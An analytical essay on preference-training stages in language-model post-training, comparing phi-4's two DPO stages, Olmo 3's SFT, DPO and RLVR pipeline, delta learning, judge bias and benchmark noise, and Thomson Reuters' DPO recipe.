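The judge-guided stage lowered DROP by 11 points on its own, and by 10.6 after the pivotal-token stage. The pivotal-token stage raised DROP by 3.3 points on its own, and by 3.7 when the judge-guided stage followed. The two effects are almost exactly additive, and together they lower the score substantially. With the pivotal-token stage alone, phi-4 scored 86.1, ahead of GPT-4o (80.9) and the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 14B (85.5), but the released model, which used both stages, scored below both of them.

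Microsoft's researchers call the DROP score "reductive" and believe it doesn't reflect how well phi-4 handles the questions. They don't explain why the score fell.

The drop in the DROP score seems likely to reflect a change in the form of the answers. DROP's automatic scorer compares the words of a short answer with those of a reference, so extra words can lower the score even when the answer is right. The researchers instructed the judge not to penalise detail, and they say phi-4 sometimes gives long answers to simple problems, though they attribute this to the many worked solutions in its data. Scores on nine of the other eleven benchmarks rose after the judge-guided stage alone, which would be odd if the model had become much worse at reasoning, but none of those benchmarks tests reading in the same way. Regrading the DROP answers with a scorer that accepts any correct phrasing would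 show how much of the loss comes from wrong answers.

IFEval is different because the researchers accept that phi-4's low score shows a real weakness. They say their synthetic data concentrated on questions and reasoning rather than strict instruction following, and that targeted data could fix the problem. The data's focus explains why phi-4 scored poorly, but not why its score fell from 66.2 to 63.0 during preference training. All three preference-trained versions scored 63.0, so using both stages lowered the score no more than using either one alone.

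Abdin and colleagues later measured phi-4's IFEval score again and got 62.3 as an average of three runs, which confirms the released model's low score. Their reasoning model, fine-tuned from phi-4, scored 83.4, and the version with added reinforcement learning scored 84.9. The fine-tuning data covered science, mathematics, code and safety, so the score recovered without a dataset aimed at instruction following. A model that reasons at length can presumably check a word limit or a required format before it answers.

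### A judge-trained stage on a judge-scored benchmark

The judge-guided stage's largest gain was 13.1 points, on ArenaHard. GPT-4o labelled that stage's pairs, and a GPT-4 model judges ArenaHard. Training could therefore raise the score by improving the answers or by moving them towards a style that GPT-4 models rate highly. Microsoft's researchers point out the connection between labeller and judge.

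In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then used both larger models to judge the two copies against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under the related judge, the model whose answers it was trained on, exceeds its average win rate under both judges, averaged over the two copies. On Arena-Hard questions, the score was 28.7%. If the average win rate is 50%, this means a copy wins about 64% of the time under the related judge and 36% under the other.

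Leakage should be milder for phi-4. When Li and colleagues used DPO instead of SFT, with the larger models only choosing between the student's answers, the leakage score fell to 7.7%. In another SFT experiment, they replaced the judges with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the models that wrote the data, and the score fell from 28.7% to 10.1%. If both reductions applied to phi-4, its leakage score would be about 2.7%. At a score of 70, a related judge would then give about 4 points more than an unrelated one. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from a smaller model and may be too low, since phi-4's pairs included answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-4t.

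Style seems to account for much of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the meaning, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They also found less leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, than on programming and writing.

Tests of whether judges favour their own answers, or those of related models, give mixed results. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points more than comparisons with human raters and unrelated judges would predict, and that GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3. On Arena-Hard questions, *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, depending on the judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall bias when GPT-5.4 judged its own use of tools, although it scored itself too highly on one measure,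 the order of the steps. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no bias when GPT-OSS-120b judged its own summaries. A judge may therefore be biased when it scores its own answers or a related model's, but the relationship alone doesn't show the size or direction of the bias.

Optimising for a judge also carries the risk that its scores keep rising while an independent judge's scores fall. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that this could happen with a judge that doesn't reason step by step, though they used reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

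Abdin and colleagues later reported an ArenaHard score of 68.1 for the same phi-4 model, down from 75.4, and attributed the difference to a new judge. GPT-4o's score fell by almost as much, from 75.6 to 69.0. Phi-4's drop of 7.3 points is more than half of the judge-guided stage's separate gain, so the choice of judge matters to the score. But phi-4 stayed just behind GPT-4o, so the change doesn't suggest that the earlier judge had especially favoured phi-4, though GPT-4o might also have benefited from a related judge. It would be useful to compare all four versions of phi-4 under an unrelated judge.

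Bias probably can't account for the whole ArenaHard result. The pivotal-token stage used no judge for its main data, yet it added 9.8 points alone and 5.6 points beyond the judge-guided stage, or between 30% and 52% of the joint gain. The judge-guided stage alone also raised HumanEval+ by 3.5 points. HumanEval+ runs the model's code against tests instead of using a judge, so the stage evidently taught phi-4 some things that GPT-4o's preferences can't explain.

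Researchers now at least reconsider which model to use as the judge. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which also ablates a preference stage, replaced AlpacaEval's original GPT-4-Turbo judge with GPT-4.1, partly for reliability and partly for cost.

### How much could be chance?

Microsoft's researchers reported one score for each version on each benchmark, with no repeated training runs. Other experiments indicate roughly how much such scores can vary.

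GPQA is the least stable of the benchmarks here with repeated results. It has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), an unchanged Qwen3-8B model scored 48.0, 56.6 and 53.5 in three test runs. That range of 8.6 points is nearly as large as phi-4's joint gain. The Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score stayed at about 62.2 each time.

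Phi-4's GPQA scores are probably steadier than this. One pass over 198 questions cannot give 47.3%, because 93 right answers make 47.0% and 94 make 47.5%, so the figure is probably an average of several passes. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the variation between training runs.

| Experiment | What varied | GPQA standard deviation | IFEval standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
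| Qwen3-8B | Three test runs | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Five test runs | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Three training seeds | 1.0 | not tested |
| Automated post-training | Two complete runs | 2.5–5.9 | 0.9–1.9 |

The Qwen3-1.7B figures come from *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), and the Gemma figures come from *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026). The last row comes from *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), whose pipeline selects its data and training steps automatically, so it can vary in more ways than a fixed recipe.

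Each interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than a single score. If the four errors are independent and equally large, the interaction's standard deviation is twice that of a single score. If each GPQA score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction's would be 4 points, and phi-4's −2.6 would be less than one standard deviation from zero. Even if each score's standard deviation were 1 point, the result would not be conclusive. Noise in the scores also makes the released model's 2.5-point lead over the pivotal-token version uncertain.

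The overlap on MMLU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance, because the interaction is larger (−4.9) and the benchmark's scores vary much less. The repeated negative interactions also suggest that the overlap is real, but they are not independent evidence, because HumanEval and HumanEval+ share their problems and all the interactions come from the same four models. If the SFT model had scored low by luck, both separate gains would look too large on every affected benchmark, and the interactions too negative.

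The same caution applies to IFEval. The three falls of 3.2 points are not independent observations, because all of them depend on the same SFT score of 66.2. If that score was high by chance, all three falls are too large. Microsoft's researchers used PhiBench to choose the data mixtures and training settings, so its gains may partly reflect choices that happened to suit that benchmark.

### What would the missing runs show?

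The judge-guided stage came last in the released model. Microsoft never reversed the order of the stages, so the ablation can't show whether that stage's large effects on ArenaHard and DROP depend on its position. Training on pivotal tokens last might have reduced the loss on DROP or the gain on ArenaHard. Reversing the order might also require new pivotal-token pairs, because pairs that suit the SFT model might suit it less well after judge-guided training.

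The judge-guided stage also used more than three times as many pairs as the pivotal-token stage. On most benchmarks with checkable answers, the pivotal-token stage still gave the larger gain, even though nearly all the answers in its pairs were single tokens. But pivotal token search uses a lot of compute to find those tokens, so a comparison at equal total compute could give a different result.

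The ablation also lacks a run with a single DPO stage on all 1.09 million pairs. Without it, the ablation shows that adding the second dataset can help, but not that training on it separately helps. Separate stages could plausibly help because the same beta might not suit both kinds of pair. The log-probability gap for a whole answer sums over many tokens, so it can change much more than the gap for one token. If the datasets were mixed, the whole answers could also dominate the updates.

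The extra stage may have helped simply by letting the model move further from the SFT model, since a new DPO stage normally resets the reference model. Running two judge-guided stages in a row, with the data split between them, would show how much of the gain comes from this reset.

The data for both preference stages also included some pairs about safety and admitting ignorance. These could have contributed to the fall on IFEval, for instance by making the model decline requests or add caveats that break a required format. The judge-guided stage had far more such pairs than the pivotal-token stage, yet the score fell by the same 3.2 points, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But a few thousand pairs might be enough for the full effect, and Microsoft's ablation includes no version trained without them.

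## What does a preference stage add between imitation and reinforcement learning?

Phi-4's post-training ended with its second DPO stage. Since late 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has instead used SFT, then one DPO stage, then RLVR. It releases the model after every stage, along with the data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also tried running RLVR straight after SFT, which helps show what the DPO stage contributes when reinforcement learning follows.

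### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The sequence comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, who post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For the DPO stage, they collected answers from their own SFT model and several others, and GPT-4o scored them. The RLVR stage then trained the model on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. These are the scores of the largest version, with 405 billion parameters:

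| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The two later stages mostly improved different benchmarks. DPO added a net 21.7 points across the ten benchmarks, and 19.4 of them came from AlpacaEval. RLVR added 10.5, of which 7.4 came from MATH.

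Ai2 then used the same recipe for OLMo 2, its own family of base models, in December 2024. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page lists Tülu 3.1, an updated version of the recipe, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Training the Think models took about 2.3 million examples for SFT, with traces mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, then 200,000 pairs for DPO and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, programs check the answers on mathematics, code and instruction following, but a language model scores the chat answers, so some judging of quality continues after DPO.

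### Pairs from a large model and a small one

Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models to answer each prompt. Few open models wrote out their reasoning when Ai2 built Olmo 3 Think, so Ai2 used delta learning instead. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one. No judge compared the answers, so the small model's must sometimes have been better, but the large model is much better on average (83.2 against 35.1 on ten benchmarks).

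*Olmo 3* directly compares training on preference pairs with training on only the chosen answers. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, with declines on all ten, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, the score fell from 67.0 to 55.1 with further SFT and rose to 72.6 with DPO.

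Ai2's researchers suggest that the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. This may be true, but Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, beat the development model on every benchmark in the test, so they were hardly weak compared with the development model's own. The mixture of prompts could also explain the result. Mathematics and code made up over 60% of the Think models' SFT examples but only about 21% of the preference prompts, so more SFT on those prompts could have pulled the model away from the skills that most of the benchmarks measure. Either way, the model benefited from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers even though imitating the chosen ones made it worse, but the test doesn't show that a model can learn from answers worse than its own.

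### Learning from worse answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes that stronger claim. Its simplest experiment measures the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | | 4.4 |
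| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings than before, while training it to prefer those answers to ones with two headings made it write far more.

The effect on general ability is much smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, though the drop with reversed pairs makes a real gain more believable.

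They also rebuilt Tülu 3's DPO stage without any strong model. Starting from the 8B SFT checkpoint and the same prompts, they took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. Generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the method didn't need the GPT-4o scoring, which they price at about $10,000.

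Why can a contrast teach when imitation can't? In one DPO step, the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r)\big]$$

so whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel. Suppose that each answer has a score for sound reasoning and another for some unhelpful habit. The student's answers score 8 and 0, the chosen answers 6 and 5, and the rejected answers 2 and 5. Imitation pulls the student towards 6 and 5, which is worse on both counts. The difference between chosen and rejected is 4 and 0, so DPO pushes towards better reasoning and leaves the habit alone.

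Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Their student learns to prefer a weak teacher's labels to those of an even weaker teacher. Even if either set of labels alone would mislead the student, the difference between them points toward a better classifier, so the student improves with high probability.

Because the method trains on the difference between the two models' responses, it can teach a bad habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. The pairs also don't show how far to take a change, and the model in the headings experiment ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

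### DPO, RLVR or both

In its main comparison, Ai2 started from the 7B Think model after SFT and tried three continuations: DPO alone, 1,000 steps of RLVR alone, and DPO followed by 1,000 steps of RLVR. The last column shows the interaction between the two stages, as it does for phi-4.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO only | RLVR only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | +0.6 |
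| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +4.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | −2.9 |
| AGIEval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | −0.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | −3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | −1.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +1.5 |
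| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | −0.3 |

BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, and AGIEval uses questions from human exams.

On average, DPO added 2.6 points, RLVR added 1.8 and the two together added 4.0. Before rounding, the combined gain was only 0.3 points less than the sum of the separate gains. The same calculation for phi-4's two preference stages, on a different set of benchmarks, gives a shortfall of 1.4 points. DPO and RLVR may overlap less because DPO trains the model on another model's answers, while RLVR trains it on its own successes.

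The interaction is negative on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, but positive interactions on GPQA and BigBench-Hard offset this in the average. On AIME 2024, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, the model with DPO alone scored higher than the model with both stages.

When Ai2 repeated its evaluations, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.4 on BigBench-Hard and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench. An interaction is about twice as noisy as a single score, so the GPQA result could be chance. The other two results are too large to be evaluation noise alone, but each route was trained only once, and these standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

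*Olmo 3* also states that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. If that refers to points gained, the averages show the opposite, since RLVR added 1.8 points directly after SFT and 1.4 after DPO. The model trained with DPO before RLVR still finished 2.2 points higher than the one that went straight from SFT to RLVR.

### Which skills does each stage change?

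The released 7B Think model seems to have used the same SFT and DPO checkpoints, since their scores are identical, but it had its own RLVR run. Its scores on some of the other benchmarks, together with IFEval, were:

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| OMEGA (harder mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
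| PopQA (short factual questions) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The stages differ most in their effect on instruction following. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 2 points, and RLVR then raised it by 12.3. The RLVR data included about 30,000 prompts with up to five checkable constraints each, some of the same kinds as in IFEval, so a large gain is unsurprising. The score on IFBench, which tests constraints left out of the training, also rose by 13.3 points, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the constraints the model was trained on.

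The drop in IFEval score during DPO probably comes from the pairs. Of the ten benchmarks on which Ai2 compared Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, IFEval had the smallest gap, at 25 points against an average of 48, so the pairs gave a relatively weak signal about following instructions. An experiment on the Instruct models supports this explanation. Training only on pairs from a large and a small model lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6, but the score was 83.0 when Ai2 mixed in pairs judged by a GPT model.

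Safety improved after both DPO and RLVR in the 7B Think model, where about 6% of the preference prompts were about safety, but not in every model in the family. The 7B Instruct model's safety score rose from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO, then fell to 87.6 after RLVR. The 32B Instruct model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, then rose to 89.5. Both Instruct models started much higher than the 7B Think model and had less room to improve.

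DPO did far more for the Instruct models' mathematics. It raised the 7B version from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 7.2 to 20.4 on AIME 2025, and RLVR then raised these scores to 87.3 and 32.5. Ai2 started the Instruct models from the Think SFT checkpoint and fine-tuned them on short answers, so they may have had reasoning ability that they weren't using before DPO. Preference training also tends to lengthen answers, which lets a model without a separate reasoning trace do more of its reasoning in the answer itself.

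### Why is the DPO model a better starting point?

Ai2's researchers tracked several benchmarks during RLVR runs that started from either the SFT model or the DPO model. On AlpacaEval, where RLVR did little to improve scores, the DPO model started and stayed ahead. On OMEGA, which RLVR targeted directly, both starting points reached about the same score. On AIME 2025, the SFT model closed most of the gap because RLVR could add little to the DPO model.

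They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. A model can raise its pass@1 score by becoming more consistent on problems it already solves some of the time, but this would leave pass@k nearly unchanged when k is large. DPO raised pass@k on the AIME problems for k up to 32, so the model could solve problems it had almost never solved before, even though its next-token choices had become less varied.

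In RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success. At 5%, the chance is 34%. A DPO stage that lifts the success rate from 2% to 5% would therefore more than double the chance that a group contains a success to reinforce, though the model would still fail 95% of the time.

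One result fits this account less well. Ai2 filtered out the problems that each starting model solved too easily. The DPO model solved more of them, so its filtered set was smaller. Yet the SFT model did about equally well with either set, so the extra problems gave it no advantage. The DPO model plausibly leads because it can solve a wider range of problems, but nobody has isolated this from DPO's other effects.

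### Mixing two kinds of pairs in one stage

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Instruct on two kinds of preference pairs in a single stage, combining pairs of large- and small-model responses with pairs judged by GPT. Microsoft never tried putting both of Phi-4's preference datasets into a single stage.

Ai2 first built the judged pairs by updating the old pipeline with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the answers. Training on these pairs raised the average score from 51.9 after SFT to 55.4, about the same as the OLMo 2 preference data (55.5). The researchers concluded that the answers had all become too good, leaving little contrast within a pair. They then included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, and the average rose to 57.4.

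| Preference data | Average | BigBench-Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| GPT-judged pairs | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Large-and-small-model pairs | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Both | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

*Olmo 3* describes the two sources as complementary. The mixture beat both, but most of its lead comes from BigBench-Hard. Without that benchmark, its advantage over using only the large-and-small-model pairs shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0. The more dependable benefit may be that the mixture kept the mathematics gain of one source without the IFEval loss. Ai2 didn't run the two datasets as separate stages, so we can't tell from its experiment whether phi-4's arrangement would have worked better.

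More pairs did not always help. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. This would be expected if pairs indicate how a model should change but not how much. Ai2 therefore tuned dataset size alongside the learning rate. Adding prompts on a subject did not always improve scores on it either. Extra code prompts lowered the code scores, presumably because the answers to them didn't differ in the right way.

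These pairs did teach the model to write needlessly long answers. In a fifth of them, the chosen answer was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn pairs, Ai2 kept only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the DPO model's scores on MATH and AIME but led to a better model after RLVR, so choosing the DPO checkpoint by benchmark scores alone would have been a mistake. Ai2 suspects that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000-token limit on the 7B model's answers during reinforcement learning.

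### Two other ways to measure the stages

Average scores can understate what DPO does for reliability. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate a problem into formal statements, check them with the program Z3, and revise them before answering. SFT used attempts that reached the right answer with sound formal support. For DPO, they paired these with attempts that failed or that reached the right answer on weak support. They then gave each model four attempts at each of 7,254 problems.

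| Model size | Stage | Attempts correct | Problems with all four correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4B | Before training | 85.6% | 64.1% |
| | SFT | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| | SFT + DPO | 97.0% | 91.7% |
| 9B | Before training | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| | SFT | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| | SFT + DPO | 97.7% | 93.4% |
| 27B | Before training | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| | SFT + DPO | 99.5% | 98.6% |

SFT produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models. In the largest, SFT slightly lowered both measures and DPO more than made up the loss, much as in Ai2's test, although on a far smaller scale. Here, DPO mainly made the models more consistent. After SFT, the 4B model already solved 99.5% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, so there were almost no new problems for DPO to help it solve.

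Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared the stages by how far they move a model's parameters, including those of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The SFT stages moved them by about 15% of their overall size, and the DPO stages by only about 0.01% to 0.1%. Shiromani then asked how much each unit of movement changes the model's next-token probabilities. If Δ is the change in the parameters, r is a random change of the same size, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each change, the "leverage" of a stage is

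$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^\top F\,\Delta}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r^\top F\,r\,]}$$

A value of 1 means training had no more effect than random noise of the same size. SFT scored about 5, DPO scored between 378 and 22,570, and RLVR after DPO scored between 410 and 665.

A stage's total effect depends on its leverage times the square of the distance it moves the parameters. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, DPO had a leverage of 1,452 and moved the parameters by 0.085%, while RLVR had a leverage of 563 and moved them by 0.053%. If random parameter changes matter equally at the two starting points, DPO changed the model's probabilities six or seven times as much as RLVR did.

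Part of DPO's high leverage comes from stopping early, since leverage falls as training moves the model further from its starting point. In small controlled runs at equal distances, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of SFT. Leverage also depends on the training settings. A plain DPO recipe had about a fifth of the leverage of Ai2's recipe on the same OLMo 2 checkpoint. The measure includes harmful changes as well as useful ones. Still, these measurements help explain how a brief DPO stage can shift so many benchmark scores.

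### Can long reinforcement learning replace DPO?

Many leading developers seem to think they can skip the preference stage. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek R1. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 went from SFT to reinforcement learning, and Zhipu's GLM-5 went from SFT to three successive reinforcement learning stages. Other 2026 recipes train a specialist model for each subject, then merge them into a single student model that writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token.

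In the same conversation, Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, hypothesises that DPO corrects small flaws left by SFT on answers that are far from what the base model would write. Olmo 3's SFT answers came from other developers' models, and a developer that generates them with its own models would have fewer flaws to correct. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part, and notes that NVIDIA reported large gains for Nemotron 3 Super from reinforcement learning on human-style preferences. So preferences often remain in these recipes, but as a reward during reinforcement learning.

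Olmo 3.1 Think 32B shows how longer reinforcement learning can affect the gains from DPO. After the first release, Ai2 resumed the RLVR run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours and took the run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
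| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

By the end of the long RLVR run, the AlpacaEval score was back at exactly its SFT level, and the PopQA score was below its SFT level. On AIME 2025, the later RLVR steps alone added more than DPO had. The same run might have reached similar results from the SFT checkpoint, though DPO may have made it faster or steadier. Ai2 never tried it without DPO. In the 7B comparison, the model given 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT checkpoint scored lower than the one given DPO alone (71.9 against 72.7). For a developer without the budget for months of GPU time, one pass of DPO over 200,000 pairs looks like good value.

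The missing experiment is to run RLVR from both checkpoints until the scores stop rising. On small models, this may soon take little compute. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and reports that even the smallest can improve substantially at mathematics with little post-training compute.

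## Do repeated preference stages help in other models?

Phi-4 had two preference stages and Olmo 3 had one. Developers usually add another stage for one of three reasons. They may want to teach a different skill, as Microsoft did with pivotal tokens and judged answers. They may want to repeat the same type of training on fresh answers, because the improved model makes different mistakes. Or they may want to move from offline to online DPO. One stage can serve several of these purposes, which makes it hard to tell what produced a gain.

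### A second stage for a different skill

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, trained its Thomson models with two DPO stages that serve different purposes. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2026 recipe in *Thomson*. They started from two open models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger with 397 billion parameters. They trained these on company documents and general text, then averaged the new weights with the old ones to recover abilities that this training had damaged. They then ran the two DPO stages and two reinforcement learning stages.

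There was no standalone SFT stage. In the researchers' tests, SFT quickly damaged the models' general abilities, even with a broad mixture of data, while DPO did much less harm. They kept some imitation by adding an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar h(y_c) - \bar h(y_r)\big]\Big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c), \qquad \bar h(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{|y|}$$

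Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it stops a long answer from producing a large margin just because it has more tokens. The SFT term keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling along with the rejected one's. Chen and colleagues set its weight, α, high for datasets with one right answer or a strict format, and at or near zero for style, helpfulness and refusals, where many answers are acceptable.

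The first stage covers a broad range of subjects, and some of its pairs are meant to restore general skills such as mathematics, science and instruction following. Several open models answer each prompt, and a judge from a different model family compares the answers two at a time. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen one. If the model in training ranked third or lower, its answer becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the runner-up does.

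Other pairs come from the company's documents. A language model writes a question that a document answers, and the judge, which can see the document, compares candidate answers. For legal reasoning, the researchers also extract the facts, issues and rules from a court's opinion. The chosen answer lists the rules relevant to a given issue, and the rejected answer lists rules from the same opinion that are relevant to something else.

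### Choosing the mixture

The best share for one dataset depends on the shares of all the others, so tuning them one at a time can miss good combinations. To search for a mixture automatically, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on many random mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts an untried mixture's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. They used the statistical model to help choose which mixtures to try next, on either the small model or the large one, and ran the last trials only on the large one.

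The search maximised the geometric mean of the task scores, which favours balanced performance across tasks. Scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have a geometric mean of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for two scores of 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do, so a neglected skill could hold back the later stages.

The final mixture scored 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the best human-designed mixture. These scores are standardised, so the difference is not 50 percentage points. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than the human-designed one. Developers often tune recipes on small models to save money, and this result shows the risk of doing so without checking the recipes at full size.

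Stage 1 raised scores for reasoning by 5.09%, safety and values by 4.52% and multilingual ability by 9.08%. It lowered scores for coding by 2.92% and writing by 3.29%. These are relative changes, so a coding score of 40 would fall by about 1.2 points. On the company's own subjects, summarisation improved by 5.63% and reasoning by 4.71%. After reinforcement learning, the finished large model scored higher than the original Qwen model on writing (80.3 against 77.9) but lower on coding (39.9 against 43.9).

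### Pairs that begin from the same research

The second stage trains the model to do long research tasks with search tools. A planner divides the question into steps, a researcher decides what to search for, a third role condenses the documents, and a reporter writes the result. The same language model can fill all four roles. A task involves about 17 researcher turns but only one report, so judging the report alone would do little to identify which turn went wrong.

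Chen and colleagues therefore record a task up to a chosen turn, which they call "pivotal", and have several models continue from the same history, so the two answers in a pair differ only in what happens at that turn. The method resembles phi-4's in comparing continuations of a shared prefix. But phi-4's researchers measured how much each token changed the chance of success, while Thomson's turns count as pivotal because of their role in the task, with no such measurement.

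The way of choosing the better answer depends on the turn:

- For planning and research, a stronger model's answer is the chosen one and a weaker model's is the rejected one, as in delta learning.
- For condensing documents and writing reports, a judge checks each claim against the sources. The researchers drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.10.
- For failures to search, a program checks whether the model used a search tool when it needed one. The rejected answer used none.

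The last kind of pair targets invented citations. One prompt asks for quotations from Nordic leaders about the Arctic Council. The rejected answer supplies quotations with links to news articles, although the model has not searched for anything. The chosen answer consists of three search requests. Every link in a rejected answer of this kind must be invented, and a typical answer contains seven. All the models tested invented links at least occasionally, at rates that differed by a factor of about 100. The check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it rewards any search, even a pointless one.

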